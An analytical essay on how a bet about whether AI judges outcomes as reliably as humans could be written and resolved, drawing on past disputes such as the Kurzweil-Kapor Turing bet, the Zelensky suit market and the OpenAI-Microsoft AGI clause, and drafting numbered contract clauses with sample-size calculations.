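Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the one the teams would naturally converge on, if each expects the others to aim for accuracy. That is plausible when the question is the number of pandemic deaths. But Ines can be sure of her own view on the flood pair and equally sure that the other team will favour B. Reciprocal scoring then pays her to say B, even if she disagrees. Karger et al. answer a similar worry about biased colleagues by choosing forecasters with strong records, but nobody has a record of being right about how much a neighbourhood is worth.

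With the truth serum and peer prediction, Ines is at least asked for her own answer, but they can reward her for giving it only if her opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose a large survey has already shown that 30% of the town prefers A and 70% prefers B, and every rater has read it. They all predict 30% and 70%, the panel splits as predicted, and the truth serum's score for either answer is ln 1 = 0, so Ines earns nothing extra by being honest. Peer prediction also fails, because her report no longer changes what the organisers expect from the next rater. Long-standing disputes over values are often like this, since both sides know roughly how many people disagree with them.

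The payments can even reward lying when people don't share the same expectations. Suppose Kay prefers B and thinks 60% of the raters agree with her. She also thinks the others overestimate support for B and will predict 80% for B and 20% for A. By her estimates, saying B would earn ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29 and saying A would earn ln(0.4 / 0.2) = +0.69. Prelec assumes that raters share a starting view, which rules out raters like Kay. There may be many such raters in a town where hill and river residents distrust each other's picture of public opinion.

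Even when the payments work perfectly, they only make the reports honest. If all ten raters honestly overlook the forty families, they will predict each other very well and be paid well. A rater who notices the families and says so may earn less than the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues' last forecaster would have seen more forecasts than anyone else, but wouldn't learn about the families from them if no earlier forecaster had mentioned them.

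A bettor might still want to pay the panel this way, because honest raters set a better standard than bored or timid ones. But it would be a mistake to enter the AI in the same contest and declare whoever earns the most the winner, because much of the money goes to whoever best predicts what others will say, and the sceptic may already accept that AI is good at this.

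## How have bets on contested questions been settled?

Even when raters are honest, a bet still needs a resolver. People have had to find resolvers for questions without an agreed answer, sometimes with a lot of money at stake.

### A Turing test with written rules

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to a charity connected to the winner, not to the winner himself. If Kapor wins, it goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he helped found, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

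Turing's description of his test left out much of what a bet needs. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil notes that Turing didn't specify how long the questioning should last, or how sophisticated the judge and the "human foils" (the people the computer competes against) should be. Under the rules of his bet, as quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a committee uses "its best judgment" to appoint three judges and three foils, and a session has at least three trials.

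In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three foils for two hours each. The judge then decides whether each one is human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Even if the computer were so convincing that the judges could only rank the four at random, it would fail the ranking requirement in about 44% of trials, as would a human in its place. This gives Kapor an advantage that isn't obvious from the phrase "pass the Turing test", and a bet on whether an AI judges "about as reliably as humans" could easily give one side a similar hidden advantage.

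The committee's choice of judges and foils could also decide the result, as the choice of raters could with the panels. A judge who knows how chatbots usually fail is harder to fool, and a foil who gives dull, evasive answers makes the computer look better. Still, both men accepted this arrangement when neither could know whom it would favour. They can also change the rules by agreement, which is sensible for a bet that lasts 27 years.

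The bet is still open, although in 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil would have gained from a pass, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet's written rules helped because Goostman had not taken the test they describe.

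Matthew Barnett, who later made the offer to bet on outcome judgements, wrote a question about this test for the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020). Forecasters there gave an AI an 85% chance of passing by that deadline. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. One possible reason for the gap is that Manifold's question resolves "Yes" only if the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, announces that he has won. That requires somebody to organise at least 72 hours of interviews, however good the machines are.

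### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in June 2022 about AI systems that draw pictures from written descriptions. These systems often put the right objects in the wrong places, a failure of what researchers call compositionality. A commenter named Vitor thought truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building human-level AI. As Alexander recounts in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Vitor offered to bet and asked how to make the question testable.

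The bettors agreed on five image descriptions. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, with a raven holding a key perched on a woman's shoulder. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, Alexander would win if a model accurately drew three of the five by June 2025. The model would get ten tries at each description and need to succeed only once. Surge gives the stake as $3,000, while Astral Codex Ten gives it as $100.

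Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim after an independent evaluator found them insufficient. Alexander (2025) lists the later attempts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney failed in January 2024, there were unconfirmed reports late that year that Imagen 3 had succeeded, and ChatGPT 4o met the terms in June 2025.

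The 2022 claim went wrong because one of the bettors had judged the pictures himself. Even an honest bettor is more likely to see a key in a raven's beak if he hopes to see one. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, then became the judge people looked to. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but no model won. They may have overestimated the models or underestimated how strict Chen would be, and we can't tell which from the result because his satisfaction was the standard.

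The bet's wording also caused some trouble. Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs that should have been red looked more orange. Another description was of a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", which leaves open who is wearing the hat. Surge's raters agreed that it was most likely the cat. A fair judge could fill these small gaps without changing what the bet was about.

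The last disagreement was about what the win meant. Alexander had said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, accepted that Alexander had a strong case that he had won on the bet's specific terms. But in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus denied that this meant the problem was solved.

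The rule for winning was generous. Suppose a model draws each description correctly in only 10% of tries, and each try is independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions is 77%. The model would probably win despite getting nine pictures in ten wrong, which is far from mastering the task. The bet didn't require ChatGPT 4o to do better than that, though it may have been far better.

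### Was it a suit?

On Polymarket, people use cryptocurrency to trade contracts on future events. In 2025, one of its markets asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The answer would be "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in one between 22 May and 30 June. The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source but didn't define a suit.

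On 24 June, Zelensky, who had dressed in military style since Russia's invasion, attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the two appeared to be made of the same fabric, though their shape was less traditional than a classic suit. The BBC reported that he had swapped his fatigues for a "black suit". Others said it wasn't a suit because he wore no tie or because the pieces didn't match. Bankless points out that an identical market in May had resolved "No", although Zelensky had worn a similar outfit then. A trader could therefore argue for "Yes" from the news reports and for "No" from precedent.

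Polymarket leaves such disputes to a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. In the suit market, someone proposed "Yes", others challenged it and proposed "No", and after a further challenge the token holders voted for "No".

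The sums involved made people suspicious, because buying the verdict seemed cheap relative to the money being traded. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put trading in the market at $242 million, while all of UMA's tokens together were worth $95 million. Trading volume overstates how much anyone could win, because it counts the same contract every time it changes hands. But an attacker would need only enough tokens to win the vote, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes.

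Losing traders complained that some voters had money on the result, which nothing in the system prevents. DL News reports that large token holders could secretly work with traders to settle an ambiguous market in their favour, but UMA's head, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence that anyone had done so. The same problem would be hard to rule out in any bet whose resolvers can also stake money on the outcome.

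Voters without a bet also have a reason not to vote honestly, because those who end up in the minority pay a penalty. Votes are secret, but someone who thought Zelensky was wearing a suit and expected most votes to go to "No" would expect to lose money by voting "Yes". Paying raters for agreement has the same weakness. This weakness does little harm when everyone can see the right answer, because voters then expect each other to choose it, but in the suit market the right answer was not obvious.

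### A panel to recognise artificial general intelligence

The fourth case is a contract rather than a bet. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is vague for a clause worth billions, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows how the companies tried to replace it.

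According to a press report that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft said OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Judging whether systems have that ability requires a forecast, because accounts show only the profits already made. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a mediocre system with good advertising, while a brilliant system might earn much less if competitors sold one just as good.

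In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want AGI recognised early and Microsoft had one to want it recognised late, so neither could credibly decide alone whether AGI had been achieved.

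But outsiders couldn't tell how independent the panel would be. The Decoder reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. They may have agreed on more in private, since in a joint statement in February 2026 they referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" and said it was unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

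Two months later, the clause seems to have disappeared. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. The panel, which never publicly ruled on anything, no longer exists either, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

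The companies thus replaced the disputed concept with dates and a cap. They could do this because they mainly needed to know who would pay whom, and for how long. Barnett and a sceptic cannot do the same, because the disputed concept is what they want to bet on.

### Language models as resolvers

Several people have proposed replacing interested human resolvers with AI. In January 2026, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall suggested that whoever writes a contract should also name the exact language model that will settle it and the exact prompt it will get. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he argues that traders could inspect both before betting, that nobody could change them later, and that a model can't be bribed and owns no tokens. He concedes that someone could still plant false stories in the news sources the model reads. (The investment firm that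 published the proposal has its own interest in prediction markets, having invested in Kalshi, a large American one.)

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether AI models could settle bets, using 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Three models from different developers each read the same search results and answered "Yes" or "No". A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time. When the models debated instead, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models gave up correct answers when more confident models disagreed.

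Voting helped so little because the models tended to get the same questions wrong, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. If three models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kota suggests letting the models settle only the questions on which they all agree with high confidence. The models were right on 97.9% of those questions, which made up 47% of the total. Kota would send the rest, which would probably include a contested bet, to people, because the weighted vote was right on only about 70% of them.

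Models have also done fairly well on markets that people disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 such Polymarket markets and told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, and the worst in 71.4%. But the models were scored against UMA's decisions, so a model that correctly disagreed with UMA would be marked wrong. The researchers also relied on the models to follow the instruction about dates, and a model that came across UMA's decision would seem more accurate than it was.

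Hall argues that a resolver needs to be predictable but not perfect, because traders can allow for a model's known tendencies. That may be good enough for a market, but it would spoil Barnett's bet. If a named model decides which outcome in each of the 200 pairs was better, the contestants are betting on that model's tendencies, and a sceptic who thinks AI judges outcomes badly would have to accept an AI's judgement to prove it.

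Shared errors would also favour the AI contestant. Suppose the AI resolver, the AI contestant and a human contestant are each right on 80% of the pairs. If the human's errors are independent of the resolver's, the human and the resolver agree on 68% of pairs. If the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.6, about the middle of Kota's range, they agree on 87%, so the AI contestant would win by 19 points despite being no more accurate than the human. Kota's questions were factual, and the correlation on questions of value could be higher or lower.

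The circularity disappears if the model only does clerical work that both sides trust it with. It could count the panel's votes, for example, or read a report to find out which village had more families back in their homes.

### What would have ended each dispute?

We can tell the causes apart by asking what change would have ended the argument. For the suit market, a definition of "suit" would probably have been enough. Everyone had seen the same photographs, so a rule that counted any jacket and trousers of the same cloth, with or without a tie, would have left little to dispute. The large sums and the concentration of votes made people angrier, but they would have mattered much less if the answer had been clear.

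A different judge was enough to correct Alexander's 2022 claim, since the rules did not change between when he made it and when he withdrew it. The AGI clause was vaguely worded and the parties had a stake in the outcome, and a panel could have helped only with the second problem. There also seems to have been a real difference in what people valued, because being able to do most people's jobs and to earn $100 billion are separate achievements that matter to different people.

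Marcus accepted the terms and the result but denied that they measured what Alexander cared about, so neither a better definition nor a better judge would have satisfied him. Kurzweil and Kapor could end up in a similar argument, since the loser can still say that fooling three judges in typed conversation isn't intelligence.

Arguments over meaning may be less common than these cases suggest. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies 3,323 UMA votes and finds that 54% were disputes about timing, which ended with the verdict "too early" because someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. But disputes are hard to predict from the wording of the rules alone. When Wen, Zhou and Huang showed models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model classified only 57% correctly.

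Most of these disputes were about classification, and defining the terms in advance, which can settle such disputes, doesn't work well for questions of value. A trader doesn't much care how the rules define a suit, as long as he knows the definition before he buys, because he can bet under either one. Defining the better outcome in the flood pair as the one with less property damage would be just as clear, but it would decide the question Ines and Kay disagree about.

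Resolvers with a stake in the outcome are also a problem for bets on questions of value, and probably a worse one. When UMA's voters decided that Zelensky hadn't worn a suit, anyone could check their verdict against the photographs and the BBC's report. If a resolver with money on the AI rules that the town should have built the wall, there is no similar way to show that the verdict was biased, because a fair-minded person might have ruled the same way.

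## How could such a bet be written?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have turned Barnett's offer into a public bet or posted a forecasting question on his claim, though a few existing questions come close. Barnett's own question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) both ask whether a machine can pass for a person, which it could do while still judging outcomes badly. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on Manifold, is about value. For an outcome to count as "okay", existing people must avoid death and other awful fates. The world must also get at least 20% of the value that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, done correctly, could have achieved, and nobody knows how to measure that share.

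Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant given your question could tell you if it came true. Barnett's footnote fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which humans and which outcomes he meant. Metaculus also wants questions that are "not a matter of opinion". The flood pair is a matter of opinion, but a bet could be settled by what 21 particular people say about it on a particular day, since what they say is a fact.

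The site's *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes questions about what a source will report from questions about the "true answer", and treats a question as the second kind unless its author says otherwise. Barnett and a sceptic would have to state that a source's report settles their bet, since otherwise it would depend on an answer that nobody can look up.

The numbered clauses below are one way to write the contract. The dates and numbers are examples.

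### The AI and its instructions

> On March 1, 2027, Barnett's side names the exact version of one AI model in a sealed letter. That version must already be publicly available. The model runs at its developer's standard settings, with no web search and no extra training. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, always in a new conversation. Its score for the pair is the share of right answers, and a refusal counts as half right. The question is, "Which outcome is better for everyone it affects, over the next twenty years?" The AI and the people read the same 150-word descriptions.

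The letter stops Barnett from choosing a model after seeing the test, and stops the sceptic from aiming the test at one model's known weaknesses. But it also stops Barnett from using anything released after March.

The ban on extra training prevents a developer from tuning a model to the panel's earlier verdicts. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for AI forecasters, calls this kind of loophole a "trivial pathway", a way for a question to resolve as true without the thing it was meant to ask about happening.

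Asking the AI each question four times reduces the effect of luck on its score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. In that example, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of the model's score (the square of its standard error). The contract averages the four answers because counting only the most common one would give the AI the advantage that a small panel has over a single person.

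Miller advises against instead lowering the model's "temperature" (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) until it always gives the same answer. A model that would be right 60% of the time on some pair might then always be right, and one that would be right 40% of the time might always be wrong. In one of his examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't reduce.

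Clause 3 removes the ambiguity that misled Jon, but "twenty years" helps the river wall more than "two years" would, and the bettors have to choose some period.

### Choosing the outcomes

> 4. The test has 800 pairs, each about a different situation. Half are everyday choices, and half involve unfamiliar or extreme outcomes. Each side's writers submit 400 pairs of each kind, and a lottery picks 200 of each.

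The flood pair is an everyday choice. An unfamiliar pair might start with a drug that lets everyone in a country live to 150. In outcome A, the country limits each couple to one child. In outcome B, it sets no limit, and soon four generations share each flat.

The mix can decide the bet. Suppose the AI scores 84% on everyday pairs and people score 80%, while on unfamiliar pairs the AI scores 58% and people score 70%:

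| Share of unfamiliar pairs | AI | People | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.4% | 79.0% | +2.4 points |
| 50% | 71.0% | 75.0% | −4.0 points |
| 80% | 63.2% | 72.0% | −8.8 points |

If "about as reliable" means no more than 5 points behind, the AI is good enough as long as at most 56% of the pairs are unfamiliar.

No mix of pairs is neutral. A mix based on how often people ask an AI such questions would consist almost entirely of everyday pairs, which favours Barnett. The sceptic could answer that mistakes about rare disasters matter more than mistakes about parking, so pairs should be weighted by what is at stake. But someone would then have to judge how bad each outcome would be, which is the kind of judgement the test is meant to examine. Leaving topics out also affects the result. If no pair mentions animals, an AI that gives no weight to animals loses no points for it. Dropping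 the pairs that divide the panel would also bias the test.

Clause 4 makes half the pairs everyday and half unfamiliar, a compromise with no deeper justification. The bettors could instead require the AI to pass on each half separately. That would stop good results on everyday pairs from hiding bad ones on unfamiliar pairs, but each half would need as many pairs as the whole test does now. An AI exactly as good as people, with an 80% chance of passing each half, would pass both only 64% of the time.

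The bettors can't simply borrow an existing test. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik surveyed tests of machines' ethical competence and found no agreed standards for them. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, question whether one of the most cited of these tests is valid.

### Keeping the pairs out of training data

> 5. Writers start after March 1, 2027. They work offline, don't use published dilemmas and don't test drafts on any AI. On June 1, the organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the chosen pairs, and after the test they publish the pairs themselves.

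An AI that has seen a pair and its verdict during training can repeat the verdict without judging anything. Calderon and colleagues warn that this may have happened with two popular datasets in their study, SummEval and MT-Bench. They reduced the risk by using mostly recent, little-known datasets, including one that researchers have to request. Clause 5 goes further by having the writers start only after the model's version is fixed.

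The ban on trying drafts on the model protects Barnett. If a model gets one pair in ten wrong, a writer who tested 4,000 draft pairs on it could submit only the 400 it got wrong.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests requiring test makers to disclose who made a test and how it was made and checked, but not necessarily the questions still in use. The organisers can therefore publish the writers' instructions and qualifications in advance. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of pairs. Anyone can recalculate it later to confirm that nobody swapped a pair after the answers came in.

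New pairs can still resemble old ones, so the organisers could add fifty unscored pairs that retell famous dilemmas with the decisive detail changed. A model that still gives the famous answer is probably repeating it from memory. The developer may also see the pairs once the test begins, so the AI should answer all of them within a day.

### The people the AI has to match

> 6. Forty adults from the same population as the panel, but not on it, judge 20 pairs each. Their average is the human score.

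This clause makes "humans" mean individual adults, not groups that deliberate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, has a useful list of what to record about a human baseline, including how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications, their working conditions, and any differences from the AI's test. One difference here is that people judge each pair once and the AI judges it four times, which makes the AI's score steadier but doesn't raise it on average.

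### How close is "about as reliable"?

> 7. Barnett's side wins if a one-sided test at the 5% level shows that the AI is less than 5 points behind the human score. The sceptic wins if a one-sided test at the same level shows that it is more than 5 points behind. Otherwise both get their stakes back.

A person who scores 75% does 25 points better than a coin toss, so a 5-point margin allows the AI's advantage over chance to be a fifth smaller. Calderon and colleagues allowed larger margins, though on a different scale: 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. A much smaller margin is hard to test. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

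Suppose the AI and a person both have a true score of 75%, and each judges 200 pairs. If we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

Two equally good contestants could therefore easily finish 4 points apart. To win under clause 7, the AI would have to score at least 1.645 standard errors above a mark set 5 points below the person's score, so it would have to finish about 2 points ahead. An AI as good as the person would do that only 31% of the time.

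To raise its chance to 80%, the bettors need

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.375 / 0.05² ≈ 930 pairs

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, the 0.842 from the 80% chance, and 0.375 is the variance of the difference on a single pair. Miller's version uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because he tests for a difference in either direction, which would raise the number of pairs to about 1,180. The margin matters most because the formula squares it. A margin of 10 points needs about 230 pairs, and one of 2 points needs about 5,800.

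The bettors can use many fewer pairs if they compare the two contestants' results on each pair. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If their results were independent, exactly one contestant would be right on 37.5% of pairs. But people and AI will probably find many of the same pairs easy. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, that share falls to 18.75%, and about 460 pairs are enough.

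Sampling people pushes the number back up. The calculation so far assumes that the person's true score is the human score, but people differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of ten people would then typically be about 2.5 points too high or too low, however many pairs they judged, and the test can tolerate a standard error of only 2 points in total. If each pair goes to one person, the bettors need:

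| People in the human baseline | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 2,150 |
| 40 | About 740 |
| 100 | About 530 |

This is why the contract has forty people and 800 pairs. The panel that supplies the right answers is also a sample, which adds error if the panel is supposed to represent a whole country, but not if the bettors accept those particular people as their standard.

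Each pair needs its own situation because pairs that share one aren't independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Such oversights may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Bettors who relied on those standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many pairs as they planned.

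Returning the stakes after an unclear result protects both sides from bad luck, but it may leave the bet unsettled. If the AI is truly 5 points behind, the stakes would be returned 90% of the time. The two sides could instead agree that Barnett wins whenever the AI's measured score is no more than 5 points behind. The bet would then always have a winner, but Barnett would win half the time if the AI is truly 5 points behind.

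### Three versions of the resolution clause

The contract still doesn't say which answers are right. The cheapest version uses the panel's first answers:

> 8a. The right answer is the one that most of the 21 panel members chose after reading the pair once, alone.

At thirty seconds per answer, the panel would need 140 hours in total. Barnett's side has to accept that the AI will lose points whenever its answer reflects something the panel missed. The sceptic has to accept that agreeing with a majority counts as good judgement, even on unfamiliar outcomes and even if the model mainly learned to give answers its raters liked.

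The bettors could let the panel think first:

> 8b. The right answer is the one that most of the 21 members choose in a private vote, after reading four pages, two from each side, and discussing the pair for an hour.

The AI and the forty people would read the same four pages but not hear the discussion. With 800 pairs, the discussions alone would take 16,800 hours of the panel's time. With 100 pairs they would take 2,100 hours, but the margin would have to grow to about 11 points to keep the 80% chance. The sceptic would then have to accept as "about as reliable" an AI whose advantage over a coin flip is only slightly more than half of people's. He would also have to accept that an hour's discussion is enough, and that any mistake that survives it will count as the truth. Barnett's side would have to let an opponent write half the briefing, and accept that the AI may lose because the discussion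 took an unexpected turn.

A third version waits for events, using a lottery between villages like the one described earlier:

> 8c. Each pair consists of two similar flooded villages. A lottery decides which village gets repairs and which gets cash. The right answer is the village with the larger share of families back in their homes on June 1, 2028.

Clause 3 would then require a prediction, and clause 4 would lose the unfamiliar half of its cases, since no government can hold hundreds of lotteries for a drug that lets people live to 150. The sceptic would therefore give up the cases on which he most expects the AI to fail, while Barnett would have to drop the word "valuable", because the bet would now be about forecasting one measure that both sides accept.

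He also has to accept that luck will affect the result more. If the village with better prospects does better only 70% of the time, an AI that picks it 5 percentage points less often than people do will finish only 2 points behind in the results. Detecting that gap takes about 2,900 pairs of villages. If the bettors keep the margin at 5 points in the results, about 460 pairs are enough by the same calculation, but the sceptic then allows the AI to be 12.5 points worse at picking the village with better prospects. In return, only this version of the bet lets the AI win points for being right when the whole panel would have been wrong.

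### What voids the bet

> 9. The bet is void if, before anyone has calculated a score, the model becomes unavailable, more than four of the forty people drop out, or an outsider publishes any of the pairs. A side that leaks pairs or tries them on an AI loses.
>
> 10. An arbiter with no stake, named when the bettors sign, decides anything these clauses don't cover.

Whoever expects to lose will look for a reason to cancel, so the grounds for cancelling have to be outside both sides' control, and the deadline for cancelling has to pass before anyone knows the score. A leak by one of the bettors has to do more than void the bet, because otherwise a worried bettor could leak a pair and get his money back.

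The bet needs an arbiter because even careful clauses leave gaps. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and an arbiter had to decide. Barnett and the sceptic should choose theirs at the start, before either knows who would benefit from the gaps. They could also appoint a small group, like the "resolution council" that *Long list of AI questions* proposes for questions that need a subjective verdict.

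Finally, the contract needs a title no broader than its clauses. Metaculus asks the same of its own questions, though one contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on LessWrong, says that they quite often resolve against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of a technicality. With clause 8a, "Can AI tell good outcomes from bad?" would be too broad. A more accurate title would be "Will an AI model available in March 2027 agree with a panel about as often as individual adults do?"
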